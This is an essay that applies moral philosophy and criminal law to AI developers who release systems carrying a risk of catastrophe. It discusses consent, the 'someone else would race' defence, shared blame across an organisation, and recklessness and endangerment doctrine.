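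The choice between ex ante and ex post matters less if a catastrophe would kill everyone. With vaccine 2, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying, but it is almost certain that some child will die. With extinction, each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that anyone dies. As long as the ex post view also discounts a loss by the chance that anyone suffers it, both views require A to justify a 10% chance of death to each person.

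Some people might accept that justification. A child who would otherwise live another 70 years loses seven expected years from A's gamble. A patient who would die during the months C takes for precautions, but would live 20 more years if A's system cured him, gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 expected years. If only the strongest individual claim counts, this one patient's claim outweighs the weaker claims of billions of people. That is hard to believe, and contractualists could resist it by saying that people have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to rescue them, or by letting numbers count when the claims are of roughly similar strength.

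### The cost of waiting

The developers' best argument is that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Bostrom (2026) makes this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The condition is ordinary human mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day, according to a line quoted in Häggström's *full speed ahead*. When he considers only people who are already alive, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

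A simple count of deaths is less favourable to A. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 13 years at the current rate. To break even, A's gamble would have to bring AI forward by 13 years, or by about two and a half years if the risk were 2%. Waiting for C's precautions would presumably delay AI by much less than A needs to break even.

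Counting years of life makes the gamble look much better. In Bostrom's simplest model, if people would otherwise have about 40 years left and superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable (1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97). But the same reasoning would justify killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Frick's view seems to justify this plan too, since everyone's prospects would improve slightly, from 40 years to 42.

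Bostrom cautions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. Häggström is "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this kind of analysis literally as a guide to policy. One reply to the surgery analogy is that surgeons ask their patients first. They also postpone operations that will soon be safer, unless the patient can't wait. Some people can't wait for AI, but most of the people A endangered were not about to die.

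### Who has to show that the risk is small?

A real developer could say that the risk is nowhere near 10%, and since estimates vary so widely, it might sincerely believe this.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Assuming companies and governments did nothing new, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, it was still above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. The estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and by eight points to 9% for misalignment.

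"Catastrophe" here means something much milder than extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with A's 10%, although they look close to it. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. They also describe their figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. Still, they say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks.

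A developer that sincerely believes the risk is 0.1% is less reckless than A, but we have a reason to distrust its estimate. Suppose ten developers could release equally dangerous systems, and each honestly estimates the risk with some random error. The one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release. So a developer whose estimate is much lower than everyone else's should suspect that it has made a mistake.

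Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who must convincingly show before deployment that the risk is small. This seems fair, since they create the risk, hold most of the evidence and cannot undo an extinction. But a burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and bans can also cause deaths. In Aaronson's account of nuclear power, for example, activists in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain that they were saving the world, but they increased its reliance on fossil fuels by making nuclear power ever more expensive.

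Häggström asks developers to show that the risk is small, which incomplete evidence could do, though they could not meet a standard that required test results proving a system is aligned. Oberdiek, whose book on risk is reviewed in Jotwell, has a less demanding version. He thinks people must take reasonable care to investigate the relevant facts before they act, with allowance for how much they can be expected to find out. A can't defend itself even under this version, because its own investigation had put the risk at 10%.

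### Can everyone consent?

In medicine, a patient can agree to a risk that would be wrong to impose without asking. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, doubts that consent can work this way for large projects. As Häggström reports the problem, if every affected person has a veto, one refusal can stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks we should not call the result informed consent.

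MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, agrees that actual consent is impossible when a decision affects large numbers of people. But he thinks consent is still the most promising way to justify such decisions, so we should ask what a reasonable person would agree to. This avoids giving each person a veto, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. A's executives would be poor judges, because they stand to profit and may not share other people's values. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people who develop AI lean towards utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, and that their views are far from representative of the public's.

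Another approach is to make decision-makers share the danger. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, cite Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more than anyone about where he has cut corners, so he should have the most to fear from a collapse. A's staff would also die in an extinction, but they might be well protected from a smaller catastrophe. Taleb and Sandis say that sharing the danger may not be enough, and that some people should never be allowed to make certain decisions involving systemic risk.

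Häggström wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks developers would need this consent even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because it is likely to transform work and the rest of society. A vote would not satisfy Hansson, since the minority still couldn't opt out, but they would at least have had a chance to persuade the others. A harder problem is that a catastrophe would affect people in other countries. American voters could authorise an American company to endanger Americans, but they have no obvious right to accept a 10% risk for people in Kenya or Brazil, so Häggström's proposal would also need something like an international agreement.

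Any form of consent would also require A to disclose its estimate. If A told voters only that its tests were mostly reassuring and they approved the release, they would not have agreed to a 10% chance of catastrophe.

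## Does it excuse a developer that a rival would have taken the same gamble?

A never asked the people it endangered whether they accepted a 10% risk, but it may reply that they would have faced a bigger one if it had held back. Suppose a careless rival was about to release a similar system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If A released its system first and the rival gave up, A halved the danger to everyone and could defend the release as the lesser evil.

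Anthropic has adopted something close to this argument as official policy. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, but is likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

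Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make its rivals safer too. They can copy its published safety methods, and they have to compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

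### When does a careful developer lower the risk?

The defence depends on what the rival does after A enters.

| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A stays out and the rival releases its system | 20% |
| A releases its system and the rival gives up | 10% |
| Both release their systems, with independent risks | 28% |
| Both release, and competition makes both less careful (15% and 25%) | 36% |

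The third figure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8). If the two systems would fail for the same reasons, the total could be as low as 20%, but A would still have done nothing to reduce the danger.

Even if the rival is certain to go ahead unless A stops it, A lowers the total risk by joining the race only if it has a good chance of stopping the rival. If that chance is q, the total risk with A in the race is 0.10 + 0.18(1 − q), which is below 20% only if q is more than about 44%. If A can't stop the rival, it could try to make the rival safer, as Amodei hopes. But because A's own gamble adds a 10% risk, A would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% just to keep the total at 20%.

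The comparison also depends on when the rival would have released its system. The 20% figure is its risk if it releases today. Without pressure from a competitor, it might have waited three years, and better methods might by then have reduced its risk to 8%. In that case, A's early release would have made things worse, even if it drove the rival out of business.

A could also have taken C's precautions, which would have reduced its risk to 1%, but the rival might have deployed first while A was still running tests. If the chance of that is p, and whoever deploys first stops the other, the total risk from waiting is 0.2p + 0.01(1 − p). This is less than 10% unless p is above 47%. So A has to show that the rival would probably have deployed first during the months the precautions would have taken, not just that the rival was dangerous.

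Amodei accepts a tension here, because a company in the lead has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads others into both the race to superintelligence and the race to better safety practices. He thinks the second does not make up for the first, because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". A company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei himself says, though with less influence.

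### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith rejects most of the defences a developer might offer, but he takes the argument about rivals seriously. Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he studied the risks of AI. In November 2025 he explained why he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

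He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause this or play an important part. He did not think any developer had a plan for building superintelligence that a prudent and well-coordinated civilisation would accept. The best plan he knew of was either to get lucky, because the problem turns out not to need much new science, or to have AI systems solve it under intense commercial and political pressure. A developer relying on the first option is hoping for the same luck as Developer A.

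Carlsmith concluded that the benefits of superintelligence, such as better medicine and economic growth, do not currently justify the risk of building it. He thought this was probably true even for a selfish person who cared only about the near future, who would do better to wait a few years for safer methods. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway, and even that can be a bad argument, for example when a person mainly wants to be involved. He also held that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and he supported efforts to prevent this.

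He joined Anthropic nonetheless. He judged that it does more good than harm in expectation because it is unusually likely to take steps such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he was wary of counting on good deeds that would cost the company a lot of money. He thought some people could rightly work there even if it did more harm than good. He didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, but he could imagine a time when it should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

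These views are consistent, because someone can want a law against a dangerous business and still think the least dangerous firm should stay open until there is one. But the argument is about whether Anthropic should exist and whether Carlsmith should work there. It doesn't show that any particular release is justified, because a company that does good overall can still take a gamble it could have avoided.

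### Do the rivals want to race?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic, defended working there in a July 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin. He rated humanity's handling of AI at close to zero out of ten. He agreed that racing would be wrong if everyone wanted to go slowly and sped up only to beat the others. He compared this to littering, where each person should do what they want everyone to do.

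But he emphatically denied that AI is like this. He argued that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic pulled out and would find it easier to win and recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He would welcome this but thought the overall effect would be bad, because the world would lose companies willing to develop cheap safety measures and report what their models can do. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he was "not exactly a neutral party".

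The rivals' attitudes may have changed since then. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably. Welcoming a proposal is easy, so this is weak evidence that either would slow down. But it gives a developer less reason to assume, without asking, that its rivals would refuse.

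Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November the company announced a six-week delay to the release of its next model, which Amodei said he might extend in January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) instead describes a delay to training. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Six weeks is too short to show whether a reckless competitor would fill the gap left by a long pause, but the delay does suggest that a developer can take some extra precautions without ruining itself, and C's might have been of this kind.

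Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, doubt that the careful developers are careful enough for the comparison to matter. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book, argues that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless" and that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve". In a normal industry, nobody would praise a company's restraint while it endangered billions of lives. If they are right about the technology, A might carry a 95% risk and its rival a 97% risk, and A's extra care would be almost worthless.

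They also say that a company that really believes it has no choice but to race should beg world leaders to end the race. They complained that Amodei had compared AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress, despite putting the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. He has since answered part of this complaint by calling for legislation and slower progress in his 2026 essays, but he still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

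### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). The paper begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

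Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong on that account. But he thinks people often claim to make no difference when they do. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains his best-known example. A hundred villagers each have a lunch of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits come to steal it. If each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch, he has clearly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices what any one bandit took, but all the plates end up empty. Glover holds that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, which is equivalent to taking one lunch.

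A developer's effect on the speed of the race may be like this. No single release hurries the others much, and nobody could measure how much testing a rival skipped because of it. Suppose five developers, by hurrying one another, together add five percentage points to the risk of extinction. On Glover's principle, each is responsible for one point, or 80 million expected deaths. Developer A can't treat its share as zero just because it is hard to measure.

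Glover also describes spirals, in which a small act has large effects because others respond to it. A political party that loses a few votes, for instance, looks weaker and then loses more. A's entry might attract investors to the field, and their money might fund the next careless rival.

Debates about careers have produced a similar correction. The argument that it's fine to take a job in a harmful industry because someone else would otherwise take it assumes a fixed number of jobs. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee adds to the staff instead of replacing anyone. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, says that a skilled job often stays empty if someone turns it down. There is no fixed number of places for AI developers either. If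 careful developers leave, Karnofsky expects rivals to take the investment and much of the talent, but he also expects progress to slow somewhat, so the careful developers would be only partly replaceable.

Suppose, though, that A is right and the catastrophe would have happened anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died without his shot. If that cleared them both, nobody would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. So if A and its rival both released fatal systems on the same day, neither could escape blame by pointing to the other.

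The lesser-evil defence can survive this objection because it rests on the claim that A made a difference for the better. If A's figures are right, it reduced everybody's chance of dying, whereas Parfit's gunmen did nothing to help their victim. A is then more like someone who diverts a runaway lorry from a crowded street to a quieter one. But if the lorry then kills somebody, that person still has to show that there was no empty street.

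### Justification or excuse?

Someone who offers a justification claims that their act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but claims to deserve less blame for it, or none. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, while one who speeds because a gunman threatens to shoot him has an excuse, at least if the speeding endangers more people than it saves.

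The lesser-evil defence is an attempt at justification. It succeeds only if a rival would probably have gone ahead, A had a good chance of stopping the rival or making it much safer, and A had no better option, such as C's. A must also have had evidence for all this when it chose. If A released its system to make money and later discovered that it had beaten a reckless competitor, it was lucky that the competitor existed and that its own system turned out aligned, and neither shows that it chose well.

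If the justification succeeds, it applies to B too, as do most of A's other defences. A probably shouldn't rely on a defence that it would be embarrassed to hear from B.

Some people would reject this justification even if the figures favoured it. In a case from Bernard Williams that Glover also discusses, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and many people think Jim should accept. Williams thought that even if they are right, this reasoning leaves out how much it matters that Jim himself would do the killing. Those who agree with Williams might tell A to refuse to endanger anyone and leave the rival to answer for its own gamble. That seems admirable when only one's own integrity is at stake, but it is harder to justify when other people would face the 20% risk.

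If A's figures don't justify its gamble, it might still offer an excuse. The threat of losing market share is not duress, which normally involves a threat that a reasonably brave person could not be expected to resist, such as a gunman's. A's executives could have resigned without risking their lives. Ignorance might excuse them if A made an honest mistake about how dangerous its rival was. That excuse is stronger if A tried hard to find out, and weaker if it simply assumed the worst about its rival because that was the most convenient thing to believe.

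A developer that promised not to gamble must also explain why it broke its promise. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's change of policy, one critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky advocated the change, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Circumstances can justify breaking a promise, but the existence of competitors was hardly an unforeseen emergency, since Anthropic already had them when it adopted the policy in 2023.

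### The same defence for every racer

Suppose A and its rival each believe that their own system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other's carries 20%. Each concludes that it must release its system to protect the world by keeping the other from winning, but its own system is the danger that the other cites. At least one of them has the comparison wrong, and perhaps both systems really carry a 15% risk. If both developers go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 28%, compared with zero if neither does.

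A developer can sincerely believe it is safer than its rivals, because it knows its own safeguards in detail and sees mostly its rivals' failures. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI, Sam Altman argued that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. A group of OpenAI's staff later left and founded Anthropic, hoping to build AI more carefully. Both groups may have been right about the company they were worried about, but each added another company to the race.

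One might object that a defence is no good if everyone who uses it makes things worse. Glover is sceptical of asking "What if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The result is terrible if everyone releases a system with a 10% risk, but may be good if they do so to stop a rival whose system really is twice as dangerous. A will prefer the second description, but developers can act only on what they believe about their rivals, and nearly all of them can believe that a rival's system is twice as dangerous as their own. Glover also considers the worry, which seems well founded here, that people would rationalise terrible behaviour if they generally accepted no-difference arguments.

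Karnofsky would reply that some developers would race even if they had no competitors, so the defence doesn't apply to them and they deserve most of the blame for the race. A developer that races only because of these rivals is less to blame. This is a fair distinction, but outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart by asking, because both will say they are reluctant to race.

The promises a developer is willing to make are more informative. One that races only because of others loses little by promising to stop if they verifiably stop too. Anthropic has made limited promises of this kind. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed them. These promises indicate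 when the company thinks its defence would no longer hold. However, they apply only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, which is often unavailable. Without it, Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

### Dividing the blame

The discussion so far treats A as one person, but a company's decision passes through many people. Suppose A's evaluators estimate the risk at 10%. A manager tells the executives that the results are "mostly reassuring, with some uncertainty". The executives approve the release, and the engineers carry it out because the executives approved it. Each of them can say that someone else was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the whole of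 it.

One answer is to blame the company itself, whether or not a court could convict it, for having a procedure that let the figure disappear. But blaming only the company would excuse everyone inside it. If ten people knowingly approve a reckless release, each may be as blameworthy as one person who approved it alone, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. Each person's blame depends on what they knew and what they could have changed.

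The excuse that a rival would have taken the same gamble is usually weakest for executives, because they make the decision and have the most to gain from it. They tend to own the most shares, which gives them a reason to conclude that the rival is worse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision about whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and an independent trust must also explicitly approve. When the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies even partly on this argument, it must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Rules like these don't make the argument correct, but they identify who accepted it and give outsiders something to check.

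Researchers often know as much as executives but have less power. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, senior colleagues publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Few of these people could have stopped a release alone, but they could have refused to work on it, objected internally or spoken in public. If Todd is right about skilled jobs, their refusal would often have had some effect.

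Their work also differs, since a researcher who makes models more powerful adds to the danger more directly than one who looks for flaws in them. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, though a particular person's work can outweigh this. A safety researcher who reported the 10% figure clearly and argued against the release deserves little or no blame for it, and less than one who kept quiet to protect the value of their shares.

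Governments didn't build the systems, but only they can impose the same rules on every developer in a country. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Karnofsky also sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. The employees' statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so the government has known since July 2026 at the latest that many of the people building AI want this option. A government that ignores such a request is to blame for leaving its citizens exposed to the risk, and it has less excuse the longer it waits.

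A government's failure to regulate doesn't reduce A's share of the blame, just as a shortage of police doesn't make a burglar less guilty. The failure helps A's defence only by making it more likely that the rival would have gambled, and A loses even that help if it helped cause the failure. A developer that lobbied against rules that would have bound both it and its rival can hardly claim afterwards that only its own gamble could have stopped the rival from winning.

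## What do recklessness and endangerment require in law, and does it matter that no one was hurt?

When someone is accused of a crime for risking other people's lives, courts decide whether they were reckless by looking at what they knew and did at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the rules on punishment, because how severely a court can punish them depends largely on what happened afterwards.

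### The four parts of recklessness

The most influential American definition comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962. In the foreword to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), Herbert Wechsler lists thirty-four states whose criminal codes it had influenced. Section 2.02(2)(c), as it appears in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, has four requirements:

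- The person is aware of a risk and consciously disregards it.
- The risk is substantial.
- The risk is unjustifiable.
- Disregarding it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew.

Awareness depends on what the defendant actually believed. In a New York reckless assault case, the defendant testified that he had thought his gun was unloaded. According to LexPlug's *People v. Rypinski*, the appeal court ruled that the jury should have been told to consider this, because someone who really believes a gun is empty does not consciously disregard the risk that it will fire. A has no such defence, since it estimated the risk at 10%.

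Even a very large risk can be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. A's argument that it was forestalling a more dangerous rival would be a justification of this kind. The drafters admitted that they had no formula for weighing such reasons against the risk, and that any attempt to state one would "beg the question". The jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

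The word "gross" protects people who make ordinary misjudgments. A developer that ran slightly fewer tests than C would probably not be reckless, even if it ought to have run them all.

However, according to a New York decision on FindLaw, someone who takes precautions can still be reckless if they disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the precautions will fail. If C knows that a 1% risk remains after all its tests, it needs a good reason to accept that risk.

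### How small can a substantial risk be?

On the last day of the 1997 ski season at Vail, Colorado, a lift operator named Nathan Hall skied out of control straight down a steep, bumpy slope and killed a man below him. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. A lower court dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not.

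The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test in *People v. Hall* (2000) and sent Hall to trial. It held that a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a risk well below 50% can be substantial if someone might die. It also held that a jury could infer that Hall knew the danger, because he was a former racer with training in skier safety. Under the lower court's test, even pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette would not have counted as reckless, because the chance of killing someone is one in six.

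Under the Colorado court's approach, A's 10% risk of catastrophe is plainly substantial. C's 1% risk probably is too. If so, C's defence depends entirely on whether the risk was justifiable and whether taking it was a gross deviation.

The law is less clear when the probability is tiny and the possible harm is enormous. If courts multiplied the two, almost any imaginable route to extinction would count as a substantial risk, which is the problem with Pascal's Wager again. But the Colorado judges spoke of weighing the two factors, not multiplying them, and their case concerned a single skier. A court could follow them and still hold that some probabilities are too small to count.

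Australian lawyers have discussed how small a risk can be enough for recklessness. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* quotes an official guide to Australia's federal criminal code, which suggests that the code's drafters chose the phrase "substantial risk" because it cannot be defined precisely. The guide reports a view from the textbook *Howard's Criminal Law* that the threshold depends on how socially acceptable the conduct is. On this view, if the conduct has no redeeming value, anything more than a "bare logical possibility" of harm is enough. A developer whose system might cure diseases could take a somewhat larger risk than a man who fires a gun for fun, though this would hardly justify a 10% chance of catastrophe. Most other textbooks are more cautious than Howard's.

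### People who do not see the risk, or do not look

English courts used to convict some people of recklessness even though they had not noticed any danger. This ended with a case in which two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a plastic dustbin. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that the boys had not realised it might spread, but the judge had to follow an earlier case, *R v Caldwell*, under which the only question was whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult.

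The House of Lords, then the highest court, overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that the judges thought someone who fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. They made an exception for people who miss the risk because they have got themselves drunk. Under the new rule, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about.

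The English rule does not require the risk to be "substantial", so even a small risk can count if there was no good reason to take it. Victoria's test is stricter. The Victorian Law Reform Commission explains that the defendant must have foreseen that harm was probable. In New South Wales, for crimes against the person other than murder, it is enough to have foreseen that harm was possible. A defendant who foresaw a 10% risk of harm would therefore meet the New South Wales test but might not meet the Victorian one.

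People who should have noticed a risk but did not may be negligent. The Model Penal Code requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable here too, and the failure to notice it must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil cases usually require only an ordinary lack of care. Some lawyers think nobody should be punished for a danger they never noticed. The Code's drafters replied, in the passage the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, that the threat of punishment gives people another reason to think before they act. But they thought most crimes should require more than negligence.

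The difference mattered in Hall's case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, the jury found him guilty of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime than reckless manslaughter. Perhaps the jurors were not sure he had been thinking about the danger as he came down the slope.

Wilful blindness is the legal term for deliberately avoiding the truth. It matters mainly for crimes that require knowledge. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court also required the defendant to have taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

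Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is dangerous, and cancels a test because it is afraid of what the test will show. Wilful blindness would not establish that the developer knew of the danger, because it requires awareness of a high probability. But the developer could easily be reckless, because it was aware of the risk and chose not to investigate.

A developer that never thought about the risk would be at most negligent. This gives companies an incentive not to assess risks, because A's careful written estimate is the evidence a prosecutor would need to prove awareness. Punishing gross negligence as well reduces this incentive, since a company that never assessed the risk could still be punished.

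### Crimes of creating danger

If nobody is hurt, a prosecutor usually needs an endangerment offence, a crime of creating danger. Legal systems define these offences very differently.

| Law | What it covers | Must anyone have been in actual danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | Reckless conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury | Apparently not |
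| New York Penal Law, sections 120.20 and 120.25 | Recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury or, for the graver offence, a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to life | Yes |
| England: Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 3 | An employer's failure to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that its work does not expose outsiders to risks | No, a possibility of danger is enough |
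| French Penal Code, article 223-1 | Directly exposing someone to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by clearly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty | Yes |
| German concrete endangerment offences | Specified conduct that puts a particular person, or valuable property, in danger | Yes |
| German abstract endangerment offences | Conduct that legislators consider dangerous in general | No |

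England has no general crime of reckless endangerment, only narrower ones such as dangerous driving and damaging property while reckless about whether this endangers someone's life. The 1974 Act partly fills the gap for businesses, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the employer was aware of the risk.

The French offence applies only if a statute or regulation already imposes a specific safety duty. Someone who endangers people in a way that no regulation yet covers does not commit it, however reckless they are. The law is therefore least useful for new technologies, although it gives businesses clear notice of what they must not do.

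German traffic law has both abstract and concrete endangerment offences. Driving while unfit through drink is an abstract one, so a driver commits it even on an empty road. A driver who also puts someone in concrete danger commits a more serious crime. To find concrete danger, courts look for something like a near accident, in which chance largely determined whether anyone was hurt. A law against releasing AI systems without certain tests would resemble the abstract offence, because a court could convict A without asking whether its system was dangerous.

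### The gun that could not have fired

If A's system was aligned from the start, the nearest legal equivalent is a gun that could not have gone off. New York's highest court considered such a case in *People v. Davis* (1988). A man dropped his pistol during a fight, and it went off. As police chased him soon afterward, he turned, aimed at the windshield of their car from about 20 feet away and pulled the trigger. The gun didn't fire because the spent shell from when he dropped it had jammed it.

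The court decided by four votes to three that this was not reckless endangerment. Judge Simons wrote for the majority that the offence depends on the risk a person creates, and that a gun that cannot fire creates no risk of death. The prosecution had argued that the gun generally worked and had fired both before and after the incident, but the majority considered only the risk at the time.

Bellacosa, dissenting in *People v. Davis*, objected to treating the incident as a "flash-frozen moment in eternity". The gun had jammed, but another squeeze of the trigger or a knock with the palm might have cleared it. In Bellacosa's view, the officers were in grave danger throughout, even though one shot failed.

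The two opinions disagree about how long a period to consider, but both depend on whether a danger really existed. Even the dissent would do little to support a case against A if A's system would have behaved well in any situation. It would help more if the system had a hidden flaw that only rare circumstances could trigger, since the system would then be like a gun that another knock might have set off. In *People v. Chrysler* (1995), the same court upheld a conviction where a gun at someone's temple could easily have gone off by accident. The court distinguished *Davis* because nothing made a shot impossible in *Chrysler*. The New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *A Criminal Defense to Reckless Endangerment* adds that, since a 1994 decision, impossibility has also been a defence to the less serious New York offence.

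A was reckless because nobody could show that its system was aligned. But the same uncertainty might prevent a New York prosecutor from proving beyond reasonable doubt that the system was ever dangerous.

Other states avoid the problem by asking whether the conduct could have been dangerous. North Dakota's supreme court held in *State v. Meier* (1988) that creating "the potential for harm" is enough, "even if no person was actually placed in danger". The court relied on the history of the state's statute, which comes from a proposed federal code that drew on the Model Penal Code.

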